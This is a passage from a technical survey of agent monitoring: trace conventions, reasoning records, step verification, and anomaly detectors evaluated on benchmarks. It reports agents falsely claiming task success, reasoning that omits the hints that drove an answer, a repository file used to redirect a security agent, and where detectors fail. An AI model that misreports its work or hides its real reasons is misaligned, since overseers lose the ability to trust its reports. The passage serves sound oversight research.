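|---|---|---|---|
| Fields the model fills in | extra tokens and sometimes lower accuracy | designing and testing the schema | reasons, doubts and rejected options, if the model writes them down |
| Events the software captures | none, because the model's output stays the same | engineering time and storage | calls, results, durations, token counts and errors |
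| Structure extracted from free text | none, if the text really is free | further model calls and extraction errors | the steps of the written argument |

Making a model fill in fields lowers its accuracy slightly when the fields are just reasoning followed by an answer, but can lower it a lot when the schema is long. Extracting the fields from the model's text avoids this loss, but fails if a provider withholds the model's reasoning, because there is no text to extract from.

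### Common names for events

A monitoring tool can't interpret captured events without definitions of their fields. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and their details. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document searches and tool calls. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent and for running one.

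OpenTelemetry requires every model-call span to name the operation, such as `chat`, and the provider. If the call fails, the span must also include the error type. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the request settings, the input and output token counts, why the model stopped writing, and the name of the model that responded. That name can differ from the one in the request, so each has its own field.

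With these conventions, the trace of the returns run could look like this. The token counts are invented.

| Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent returns` | agent name, conversation ID, 2.9 s | customer's request, final answer |
| `chat example-model` | provider, model, 410 tokens in, 35 out, 1.2 s | instructions, messages, list of available tools |
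| `execute_tool look_up_order` | tool name, call ID, 0.1 s | order number 4417, result 3 March |
| `chat example-model` | provider, model, 460 tokens in, 40 out, stop reason, 1.5 s | messages, including "refuse" |

The first span is the parent of the other three. Each span's name combines the operation with the agent's name for the parent, or with the model or tool for the others.

The middle column is enough to detect some problems. If the agent called `look_up_order` 30 times, the trace would contain 30 spans with that name. If a reply reached its token limit, the stop reason would be `length`. Checking for that value would have exposed the truncated replies that caused much of Haiku's loss under a heavy schema. The output type field records whether the developer asked for text, JSON or an image, but not whether the model produced it.

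The default trace would not show that the agent had counted 29 days instead of 32, because it contains neither the delivery date nor the decision. It also lacks the list of available tools, which an operator needs in order to interpret a step that has no tool call. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording that list by default because it can be large.

### Why the content is missing by default

OpenTelemetry classifies instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large. Storing them may be expensive or conflict with regulations, and a company may want different people to have access to performance data and to customers' messages. Under the conventions, recording software should therefore not capture this content unless the user of that software opts in. Tool arguments and results also require an opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

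An operator who wants the content can put it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply, for example in testing before release. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. The operator can then let an engineer see the trace without seeing customers' messages. The conventions do not yet define a common form for these references, so a monitoring tool may not be able to follow them without extra work.

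Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should record the operation, provider and model names at the start of a span because it may use them to decide whether to keep the span. A decision made at that point can't depend on whether the run later fails. Under the same conventions, the function that sends content to external storage should run even for spans outside the sample, so an operator could still have the messages from a failed run after discarding its trace.

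The default leaves out data that some of the checks in the previous section need. Counting repeated calls requires only the span names. But comparing a meeting's duration with the user's request requires the request and the tool arguments, and comparing a flight table with its source requires the tool result and the model's reply. An operator who doesn't want to keep that content could run the checks inside the harness while the agent is working and store only whether each one passed.

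### Conventions that are still changing

OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells software for managing AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the new location. As of 21 August, the repository had no official release and its status was still "Development". The current conventions define operations for planning and for running a workflow.

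Field names in the generative AI conventions have changed before. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer traces. The conventions also once used a separate event for each message, but long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

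OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default, so that existing dashboards don't break. Users can switch to the new names through a setting. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and an anomaly detector that reads both has to translate between them.

Version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. Their count shows how much a model reasoned, even if the provider withholds the text, but not what the reasoning contained. Wang makes the same point about agent spans, which can show the path of a run without exposing the model's private reasoning.

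### Who does the recording

Agents follow a published convention only if someone writes instrumentation, the code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this work. For each new agent framework, engineers have to find where to attach the code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes, which takes substantial time.

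OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code, then use a program called Weaver to check the resulting data against the conventions. Human engineers review the plan and the code.

Providers can also produce traces themselves. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026. Developers can send traces from Anthropic's model interface, managed agents and software libraries to the monitoring tools they already use.

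A framework's instrumentation and a provider's export can both miss steps, such as the shop's order lookup, which runs in the shop's own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that automatic instrumentation misses. Without such a span, the trace would show that the model requested a lookup, but not whether the shop's software performed it or what it returned.

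### A record before every lasting change

Events show what an agent did but not the case for doing it. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a schema for recording that case. TRACE stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence. Its main fields fall into these groups:

| Fields | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `claim_type`, `reasoning_family` | determine how to test the claim |
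| Argument | `premises`, `warrants`, `defeaters` | list the starting points, the assumptions linking them to the claim, and possible objections |
| Evidence | `evidence`, `source_credibility`, `criticisms` | record the support for the claim and the challenges to it |
| Outcome | `final_status`, `failed_gates`, `missing`, `repair` | give the verdict, the failed tests and what would fix them |
| Administration | `writer_id`, `policy_version`, `revision_history` | identify the writer, the rules in force and later corrections |

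Claims about causes have five further fields. One of them records whether the available evidence is enough to estimate the effect in question.

A shortened, hypothetical record for the returns agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim_text": "Order 4417 should be refused.",
  "claim_type": "policy",
  "premises": ["Delivered 3 March", "Today is 4 April",
               "The limit is 30 days"],
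  "evidence": ["look_up_order returned 3 March"],
  "missing": ["Whether the parcel arrived damaged"],
  "final_status": "defer"
}
```

This record has a place for the damage warning that disappeared in an earlier example because the schema permitted only "accept", "refuse" or null.

The schema comes with a rule that an agent can't make a durable change without a TRACE record with a verdict. For instance, the agent can't save something to its long-term memory or get approval for a plan until the record exists. Chang and Chang compare this to a write-ahead log, in which a database records each change before making it so that it can recover from a crash. They don't claim that the record makes the model more correct.

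A writer submits the record, and a service validates it against the schema. If validation fails, the service lists the violations and stores nothing. If it succeeds, the service stores the record permanently, and any correction must be a new revision. Another program, the consumer, then reads the record, decides whether to act and adds its decision to the record.

The consumer applies its own rules to determine whether a favourable verdict is enough to act on, so a program that issues large refunds could require more evidence than one that sends reminders, even if both read the same record. The consumer must not treat an incomplete or unreadable record as approval.

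Chang and Chang illustrate the process with a flood rescue. A model that predicts the outcome of plans predicts with high confidence that a route will succeed, but its own scores show little support for the prediction and a situation unlike its training data. The system records the decision as deferred and requests a drone observation. The observation changes the claim, and the system approves a different part of the plan.

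All of this is a proposal, which the rescue only illustrates, and Chang and Chang report no performance results. They describe an implementation that enforces the rule and a benchmark for testing whether the schema can represent what it needs to, whether writers fill it in well, and whether the programs that read the records make better decisions. They leave the full evaluation to future work.

It is also unknown how much overhead writing the records adds. TRACE does not prescribe who writes them. A program can assemble a record, a model can produce one in a single structured call, or an eight-stage procedure can build one from ordinary text. The paper lists 25 main fields, not counting the causal fields. Software could fill in administrative details such as the schema version, but the rest would still be closer to Fan's heavy schema than to one with just a reasoning field and an answer.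 A developer who wants to try TRACE should therefore let the model finish reasoning, have a separate call write the record, and only then allow the action. The benchmark would compare the eight-stage procedure with a single call to show whether the extra stages justify their overhead.

Using language models to write the records also seems circular, because Chang and Chang argue that such models don't reason reliably. They respond that the schema puts each claim in a field that other software or people can check. This answer works well for some fields. For example, the harness can compare "Delivered 3 March" with the result in the lookup span. The answer is weaker for `defeaters`, since no program can easily tell whether the model has left out the most important objection. Validation alone checks only that a record has the right form, so a record, like an answer, can be valid but wrong.

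### Extracting steps from reasoning

In Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, the structure comes after the reasoning. A model solves a problem in writing, and other model calls translate its solution into short, typed steps that software can partly check. The returns agent's reasoning could become:

```
ASSUME    returns close 30 days after delivery
COMPUTE   days = date(4 April) - date(3 March)
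DEDUCE    days is more than 30, so the period has ended
CONCLUDE  refuse
```

If the agent had written that the difference was 29 days, a program that repeated the subtraction in the second line would find the error. Neither a schema nor a row of OK statuses would reveal this silent failure.

The translation takes two calls. In the first, a model is given only the problem and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. In the second, it is given the problem, the list and the reasoning, and writes the steps. If the model had the reasoning while making the list, it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violated, which would make a bad solution look good.

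The verifier then applies four tests, and the translated solution V is valid only if it passes all of them:

V = V_structure ∧ V_constraints ∧ V_steps ∧ V_conclusion

The structural test checks that every step has the fields it needs and relies only on given facts or earlier steps. The second test checks constraints, some of which must hold throughout and others only at the end. The third checks each step, with a program redoing the calculations and a language model judging the deductions. In the fourth, a language model judges whether the conclusion follows from the steps. If a test fails, the original model receives feedback identifying the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

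Zhong and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, guiding a robot through a grid, and working out family relationships from stories. The table compares it with ordinary reasoning and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer.

| Task | Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking: alone | Same model: own questions | Same model: VeryTrace | Llama 3.3 70B: alone | Llama: VeryTrace |
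|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 8.7% | 36.3% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 36.7% | 61.7% |

The Qwen model also did all the translating and judging, so Llama received feedback from a stronger model, and its gains are weak evidence for the value of the format itself. Qwen's own results are a fairer test. In mathematics it solved two more of 30 problems, which could easily be chance, and on family relationships VeryTrace did no better than having the model question itself. The 29-point gain on 300 robot planning tasks is far too large to be chance. But the model could revise its plan up to five times, and the paper doesn't compare this with allowing as many extra attempts without the translation.

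The tasks also differ in how much of the checking ordinary software could do:

| Task | Calculation steps checked by software | Constraints checked by software |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.7% | 10.8% |
| Robot planning, large grids | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| Family relationships | 2.8% | 0.8% |

When the researchers replaced the software checks with a language model's judgement, the score fell from 82% to 77% on large grids and from 91% to 84% on medium ones, but rose from 98% to 99% on small ones. In mathematics, it fell by two problems. These differences are modest but, as one would expect, they suggest that repeated calculation helps more on longer tasks. For an agent that mostly judges text, the method would be close to asking one language model to review another.

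The verifier makes too many mistakes to act alone as a detector. On a separate set of solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 runs, of which 50 were faulty, it would catch about 45 of the faulty runs but also reject about 108 of the 950 good ones. Only about three in ten rejections would be correct.

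The translation introduces its own errors. A language model rated how faithfully 400 translated plans matched the original reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't. The gap is small, so this rating would help little in deciding which verdicts to trust.

The number of extra model calls grows with the number of steps. A solution with six assumptions or deductions needs at least nine per round: two for the translation, six for the individual steps and one for the conclusion. Constraints that software can't evaluate require more calls. An operator could limit the total by checking only runs that end in a lasting change, such as a refund.

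The method also started from partly structured text. For the mathematics problems, the prompt required numbered steps with headings for premises, calculations, assumptions and changes to variables. This layout makes translation easier and may itself affect the reasoning, as the detailed prose prompt did in Fan's experiment. The results therefore don't show how well VeryTrace would work on reasoning that an agent writes without such instructions.

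Applying it to an agent would also require the operator to supply the captured tool results as facts. The first call reads only the user's request, but the returns agent gets the delivery date from a tool, so without those results the verifier would have no independent source for the date. Extraction would therefore depend on tool results, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

### Whether the written reasons drove the output

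VeryTrace tests whether a written argument is sound, but not whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. A model could reach "refuse" for some other reason and then write a flawless calculation to support that answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then having the model answer from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered part. Chang and Chang cite Lanham and colleagues (2023) for the finding that answers can stay the same after either change, which suggests that a model may have chosen its answer before writing the explanation.

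Another way is to change the question. Researchers ask it once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. The measure is

share of hints revealed = runs that mention the hint / runs in which the hint changed the answer

If a hint changed the answer in 40 runs and the reasoning mentioned it in 12 of them, the disclosure rate would be 30%. Chang and Chang report that in experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), reasoning models usually did not reveal the hints they had used. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had already found that explanations can misstate the factors behind an answer.

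The two tests can give different results for the same text, because a model may depend on every step it writes and still leave out the hint that led it to those steps. This omission is the harder problem for an operator, because nothing in the trace looks wrong. For example, an agent could approve a return because the customer's message said "most shops would accept this", and then give only reasons about dates. Models might also learn to write explanations that conceal what they are doing, which would make the text especially unreliable in the cases where the operator most needs it.

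A developer can make a record matter more by having the next step depend on it. Sun and colleagues did this with causal graphs, and swapping the graph usually changed the model's answer. TRACE applies a similar idea to actions. The program that issues a refund has to read the record first, so the verdict affects what happens. The premises listed beside the verdict may still have had no effect on it. A developer would have to test that separately, for example by changing a premise and asking for a new verdict.

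An operator can check some of an agent's statements without knowing whether its reasoning was faithful. If the agent writes that it looked up order 4417, the trace should contain a span for that lookup, with the same order number and a result. If the span is missing and the instrumentation covers that tool, the statement is false. The check works on free text or on a required field, but it needs the captured events, including the tool's arguments and result.

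## Turning a trace into anomaly signals

Comparing an agent's statement with a span checks one claim at a time, and works only if the trace can contradict the claim. An anomaly signal covers a whole run. It has four parts: a quantity that software computes from the trace, a reference that describes the quantity in normal runs, a threshold, and a response to any run that crosses the threshold. The response can range from a note for later review to stopping the agent.

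The reference matters because few values are bad in themselves. Twelve tool calls might be routine for an agent that writes market reports but very unusual for one that handles product returns.

### One signal worked through

Suppose the shop gives its returns agent more tools and counts the tool calls in each run. All the numbers here are invented. As a reference, the shop takes 20 runs that it knows went well. Eight used one call, seven used two, three used three, one used four and one used six.

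The shop accepts false alarms on 10% of good runs, so it flags any run with more than three calls, which would include two of the 20. It holds the refund for a flagged run until a person has looked at the run. Customers' complaints later reveal five failed runs, which used 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 calls. The signal flags the last three.

Two measures describe how well it did:

recall = failed runs flagged / all failed runs = 3/5 = 60%

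precision = failed runs flagged / all runs flagged = 3/(3 + 2) = 60%

Both change if the shop moves the threshold, and precision also depends on how common failures are. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random good one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_failed > s_good) + ½ · P(s_failed = s_good)

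Pairing each of the five failed runs with each of the 20 good runs gives 100 pairs. The failed run with nine calls scores higher than all 20 good runs, and the one with five calls scores higher than 19. The one with four calls scores higher than 18 and ties with one, which counts as half, so it contributes 18.5. The other two contribute 11.5 and 4. The total is 73 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.73. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 means perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means that failed runs tend to score lower than good ones.

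The failed run with a single call could be the one where the agent counted 29 days instead of 32. The shop can't catch that run by lowering the threshold without also flagging every good run.

### What software can measure

Most published signals belong to one of six families:

| Signal | Measured quantity | Reference | What the operator must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | calls that returned an error | error rate in good runs | status or text of tool results |
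| Loops | repeated calls or repeated text | repetition in good runs | tool names, arguments, sometimes text |
| Unexpected tool order | steps from one tool to another that good runs never took | tool orders in good runs | tool names |
| Length and cost | steps, tokens, seconds | usual range in good runs | a default trace |
| Distance | how far the text or the model's internal states lie from those of good runs | average of good runs | full text, or the internal states |
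| A model's verdict | another model's estimate that the run failed | instructions or training examples | usually the full text |

None of them requires the agent to fill in a schema. The first four mostly use what the harness can capture, and the last two can use free-form text. A developer can also combine several quantities in a classifier trained on labelled examples of good and bad runs.

### Sixteen features and 98% accuracy

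Pathak and colleagues trained classifiers on traces from two systems. The larger test used a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools. They gave it 525 user prompts, each with three system prompts and three language models, and computed 16 features from every trace. The features covered token counts, durations, the numbers of steps, tools and agents, the prompts, and the model.

XGBoost combines many small decision trees and learns from runs labelled as normal or anomalous. It classified 98.0% of the test runs correctly. SVDD learns a boundary around normal runs and treats everything outside it as anomalous. It reached 96.5%, so labelled failures added little. K-means groups similar runs without labels and reached 85.3%. On the second system, a research and writing assistant, the three methods scored 94.8%, 89.6% and 83.0%.

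The paper gives the size of the stock market dataset as 4,275 runs, but that figure probably has two digits swapped, since the 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725, as does 525 × 3 × 3. A program that called every run anomalous would be right 62% of the time, which matters more for interpreting the 98%.

The labels are a more serious problem. The researchers labelled a run anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, contained an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. The last rule applied to about half of the anomalous runs. Comparing two shares may well require two price lookups, and the rule labels that run anomalous even if the answer is correct.

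The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is larger, a step was repeated, so the classifier's input almost contains this part of the label. Features of this kind were consistently the most important in the researchers' own analysis. The 98% therefore shows that a classifier can recover a labelling rule from a trace, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can find runs that missed their goal.

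XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous test runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short ones in which the agent chose the wrong tools without repeating anything or triggering errors. These runs most closely resemble silent failures in ordinary use.

The researchers also don't say whether they kept the nine runs from each user prompt together when they split the runs 70-15-15 into training, validation and test sets. If they didn't, a classifier could do well on the test set by recognising prompts from the training set.

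*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much recognizing tasks from training can inflate a detector's score. The detectors had to distinguish normal sessions from sessions in which an attacker had altered tool inputs or outputs. One detector, given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, reached an AUROC of 0.898 when sessions were divided at random between training and testing, but only 0.640 when no test task had appeared in training.

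Adding argument and response text raised the second figure to 0.891. Attacks of this kind change the content of calls more than their pattern, and OpenTelemetry's default trace omits that content. But the gain may be partly an artefact, because the normal sessions came from eight models while the attacks all targeted one. The detector may have learned to recognise that model's way of writing.

### Learning the usual order of tools

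An agent with a fixed workflow calls its tools in similar orders from run to run, so a departure from those orders can reveal an attack or a mistake. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns these orders from normal runs. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log.

One of their agents suggests medical departments to patients. It looks up valid symptom keywords, uses a tool to find which departments fit, and then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. A detector that memorised complete sequences would need examples of both orders.

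TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level. The keyword tool is at level 1, the recommendation tool at level 2 and all the departments at level 3. The software then splits a run into chains that contain one tool per level:

```
keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
keywords → recommendation → psychiatry
```

Either order of departments produces the same two chains, so swapping them raises no alarm. The software flags a run that contacts orthopaedics before looking up any keywords, because that run doesn't fit the levels.

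An agent can take its steps in a familiar order and still make a mistake, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. A language model therefore summarises the conditions under which each chain of steps normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. If a new run passes the order check, a language model compares its details with those conditions.

The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong details. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for several models judging the runs, both on their own and within TraceAegis.

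| Model | Clinic: alone | Clinic: TraceAegis | Purchasing: alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

When runs were not split into chains, the clinic score with GPT-OSS fell from 0.95 to 0.50, because the summarised conditions mixed several departments together. Removing the conditions lowered the score only to 0.89.

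In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar order, whichever language model it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs with wrong details. The order check is thus dependable, at least for this agent, but the accuracy of the condition check depends on how good the language model is.

The method also worked at a technology company, where a red team (people who attack a system to test it) interfered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with an altered path. In one attack, a file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The paper gives no count of false alarms for this test, but in the clinic test with GPT-OSS, the reported precision implies TraceAegis flagged about 8% of the good runs.

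All of these agents follow a set workflow, and the researchers or the red team designed the abnormal runs. A research assistant that plans its own steps will often take a new path in a good run, so the same check could produce many more false alarms. The check would also be of little use for an agent with a single tool.

### A model trained to check runs

A developer can ask a language model whether a run went wrong, or train one to detect this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for this purpose in *TrajAD*.

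Training needs many examples of faulty runs, which are hard to collect, so the researchers made their own. They started with successful runs from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation. In each run, they inserted an error at one step and had a language model write the rest as if the error had happened naturally. A third of the errors made the task fail, a third wasted steps, and a third made the agent carry on when it should have stopped. Pairing each faulty run with its original gave 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked 500 of these runs and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases.

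| Checker | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained (TrajAD) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. The training mainly improved recall, since the untrained models tended to classify faulty runs as normal. The larger Qwen3 8B scored 79.0% after the same training, slightly less than the smaller model. TrajAD also identifies the faulty step, but it did much worse at this harder task.

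The checker seemed to generalize beyond the types of tasks it was trained on. It scored 83.1% on tasks in simulated physical environments when the researchers left all of them out of training, compared with 83.8% when they included them.

However, the checker could be learning to notice a change of writer instead of the fault itself, because a faulty run continues with text by another model, while a normal run contains only its original text. The test on unfamiliar tasks doesn't rule this out, because the researchers made those faulty runs in the same way. A test on failures that agents produced themselves would show whether the checker relies on the change of writer.

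### Distance from successful runs

Operators usually have some runs they know succeeded but few labelled failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a detector that needs only the successful runs. Its dataset, SILENT-Bench, builds on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer.

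The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task.

The detector looks at the numbers inside the model. Just before the agent acts at step t, the last layer of this model contains a list of d = 4,096 numbers, hₜ. From the successful runs, the detector computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a step is

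zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

which is a kind of average distance from normal, in standard deviations. If there were only two numbers, one of them 3 standard deviations from its mean and the other 1, the score would be √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.2. The score of the whole run is the highest zₜ of any step.

A run triggers an alarm if its score exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of successful runs, so at α = 10%, one successful run in ten would exceed the threshold. When the researchers scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference set because including it would make the run look artificially normal.

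Averaging can hide a single odd step among ordinary ones, and taking the highest score prevents this. In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), averaging the numerical representations of all steps hid odd steps this way and kept the F1 score below 0.70. Comparing each run with its task raised it to about 0.82. But in Naagarajan and Streif's own comparison, taking the highest score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets.

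The table compares their detector with simpler signals on the 660 runs.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Loops (repeated calls and text) | 0.670 | not given | not given |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unfamiliar tool order | 0.619 | not given | not given |
| Distance of transcript text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
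| Verdict of another model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The loop detector did poorly because agents that give up early tend not to repeat themselves. Only 27% of the failed runs contained a repeated call or sequence of tools, compared with 14% of the successful ones. In the data from Pathak and colleagues, repetition was part of the definition of an anomaly. The same signal can therefore work very well or be nearly useless, depending on which failures the test contains.

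Length is also unreliable, because its relationship to failure differs between domains. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. A single length limit for both domains would therefore test in the wrong direction for one of them.

The model judge, Mistral Small 24B, read each transcript and called 99% of the runs failures. Because the verdict barely varied, the probability the judge gave it was used as the signal instead, but this was no better than guessing. A successful run and an omission can end in the same polite handover and differ only in the database, which the judge couldn't see. The test used one prompt and one fairly small judge.

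In an earlier set of 165 runs, tool errors predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.684. The researchers then tested other signals on 73 failures and 62 successes in which no tool had reported an error. The model's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.624, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720. The text signal reached 0.582, which could be chance. Operators most need a signal for such runs, but the best one here ranks a failed run above a successful one only about five times in eight.

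The text signal also became weaker when an open-weight model replaced GPT-4o in the role of the customer. Its score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the detector read only the agent's side of the conversation. The internal states scored 0.781 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.810 with the open-weight model.

The advantage of internal states over counting steps is less certain than it appears in the table. With only 64 successes, the confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.708 to 0.857 for the internal states' AUROC of 0.787 and from 0.652 to 0.777 for the number of steps. The planned statistical tests compared internal states with transcript length and text, not with the number of steps. Part of the internal signal also reflects length, since its AUROC fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed the statistical link with transcript length.

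An agent that fails nine times in ten is also unlike most deployed agents. The researchers could not repeat the customer service test with other model families because those models had too few successful runs to serve as a reference. They did test four models from three families on mathematics and finance questions, giving the models a calculator and counting confident wrong answers as failures. The signal from internal states scored between 0.63 and 0.81 and beat the text signal in six of seven comparisons, though several of the gaps could be due to chance.

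The method scored each run in about a millisecond or less, and the reference worked with as few as five successful runs in the earlier set. When failures made up 30% of the supposedly successful runs in the reference, the AUROC of the internal states hardly changed, because most steps of a failed run look normal. But each kind of task needs its own reference, and the operator should rebuild it when the agent changes. Above all, the operator needs the model's internal states, which are available when the operator runs the model but generally not when the model is behind a provider's interface. An operator without that access has to rely on the other rows of the table.

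### False claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task when it has not. For example, the agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database contains none.

The main data were 9,876 customer service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes. They made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had it and may differ in other ways.

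The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, and its reasoning before a false claim tended to explain why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. An operator who read that reasoning would probably have been reassured.

Advani had five language models judge a sample of the runs, with several versions of the prompt. The best result was an AUROC of 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving that judge the full task specification did not help (0.632). The judges treated confident language as evidence of success, and they consistently rated false successes as more successful than failures that the agent had admitted. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

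A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and feeds the result to a trained classifier. On tasks absent from training, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the classifier. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The detector's success does not seem to depend on the phrases, such as "has been processed", that Advani used to pick out the false successes. Removing the 30 most important of these words from the detector's vocabulary made almost no difference, and neither did removing the closing message. But the detector is tied to its domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it scored 0.79 to 0.83.

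The paper also reports that reviewing the highest-scoring 10% of runs catches 72% of the false successes with the word-based detector and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the detector still scores higher on it.

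A second test used AppWorld, in which coding agents perform tasks in apps such as email and shopping and record "success" or "fail" in a database at the end. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record (76%), the agent had written "success". A detector that saw only the sequence of tool calls distinguished these runs from the ones recorded as "fail" with an AUROC of 0.95, but an operator can already do this by reading the recorded status. An operator needs to distinguish false claims of success from true ones, and the test doesn't show whether the detector can do that because it included no successful runs.

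In those runs, the agents often read data repeatedly and changed nothing before making a false claim, which suggests a simple check. If a task requires a change, such as a payment, and the trace contains no tool call that could have made it, a program can reject the claim without interpreting the agent's language.

### Code that passes its tests

Passing the tests is often taken as proof that a coding agent succeeded. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for "silent failures", meaning code that passes its tests but is insecure. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs.

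In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could add commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

The researchers used two further signals to screen all code that had passed. One was Bandit, which searches Python code for known security problems. The other was a risk score that rises when user input and a dangerous operation occur in the same code, and triggers an alarm at 15 points out of 100. Together they flagged 252 runs, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. In 82 of the 170, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 52 it had introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it had added a protection that an attacker could get around.

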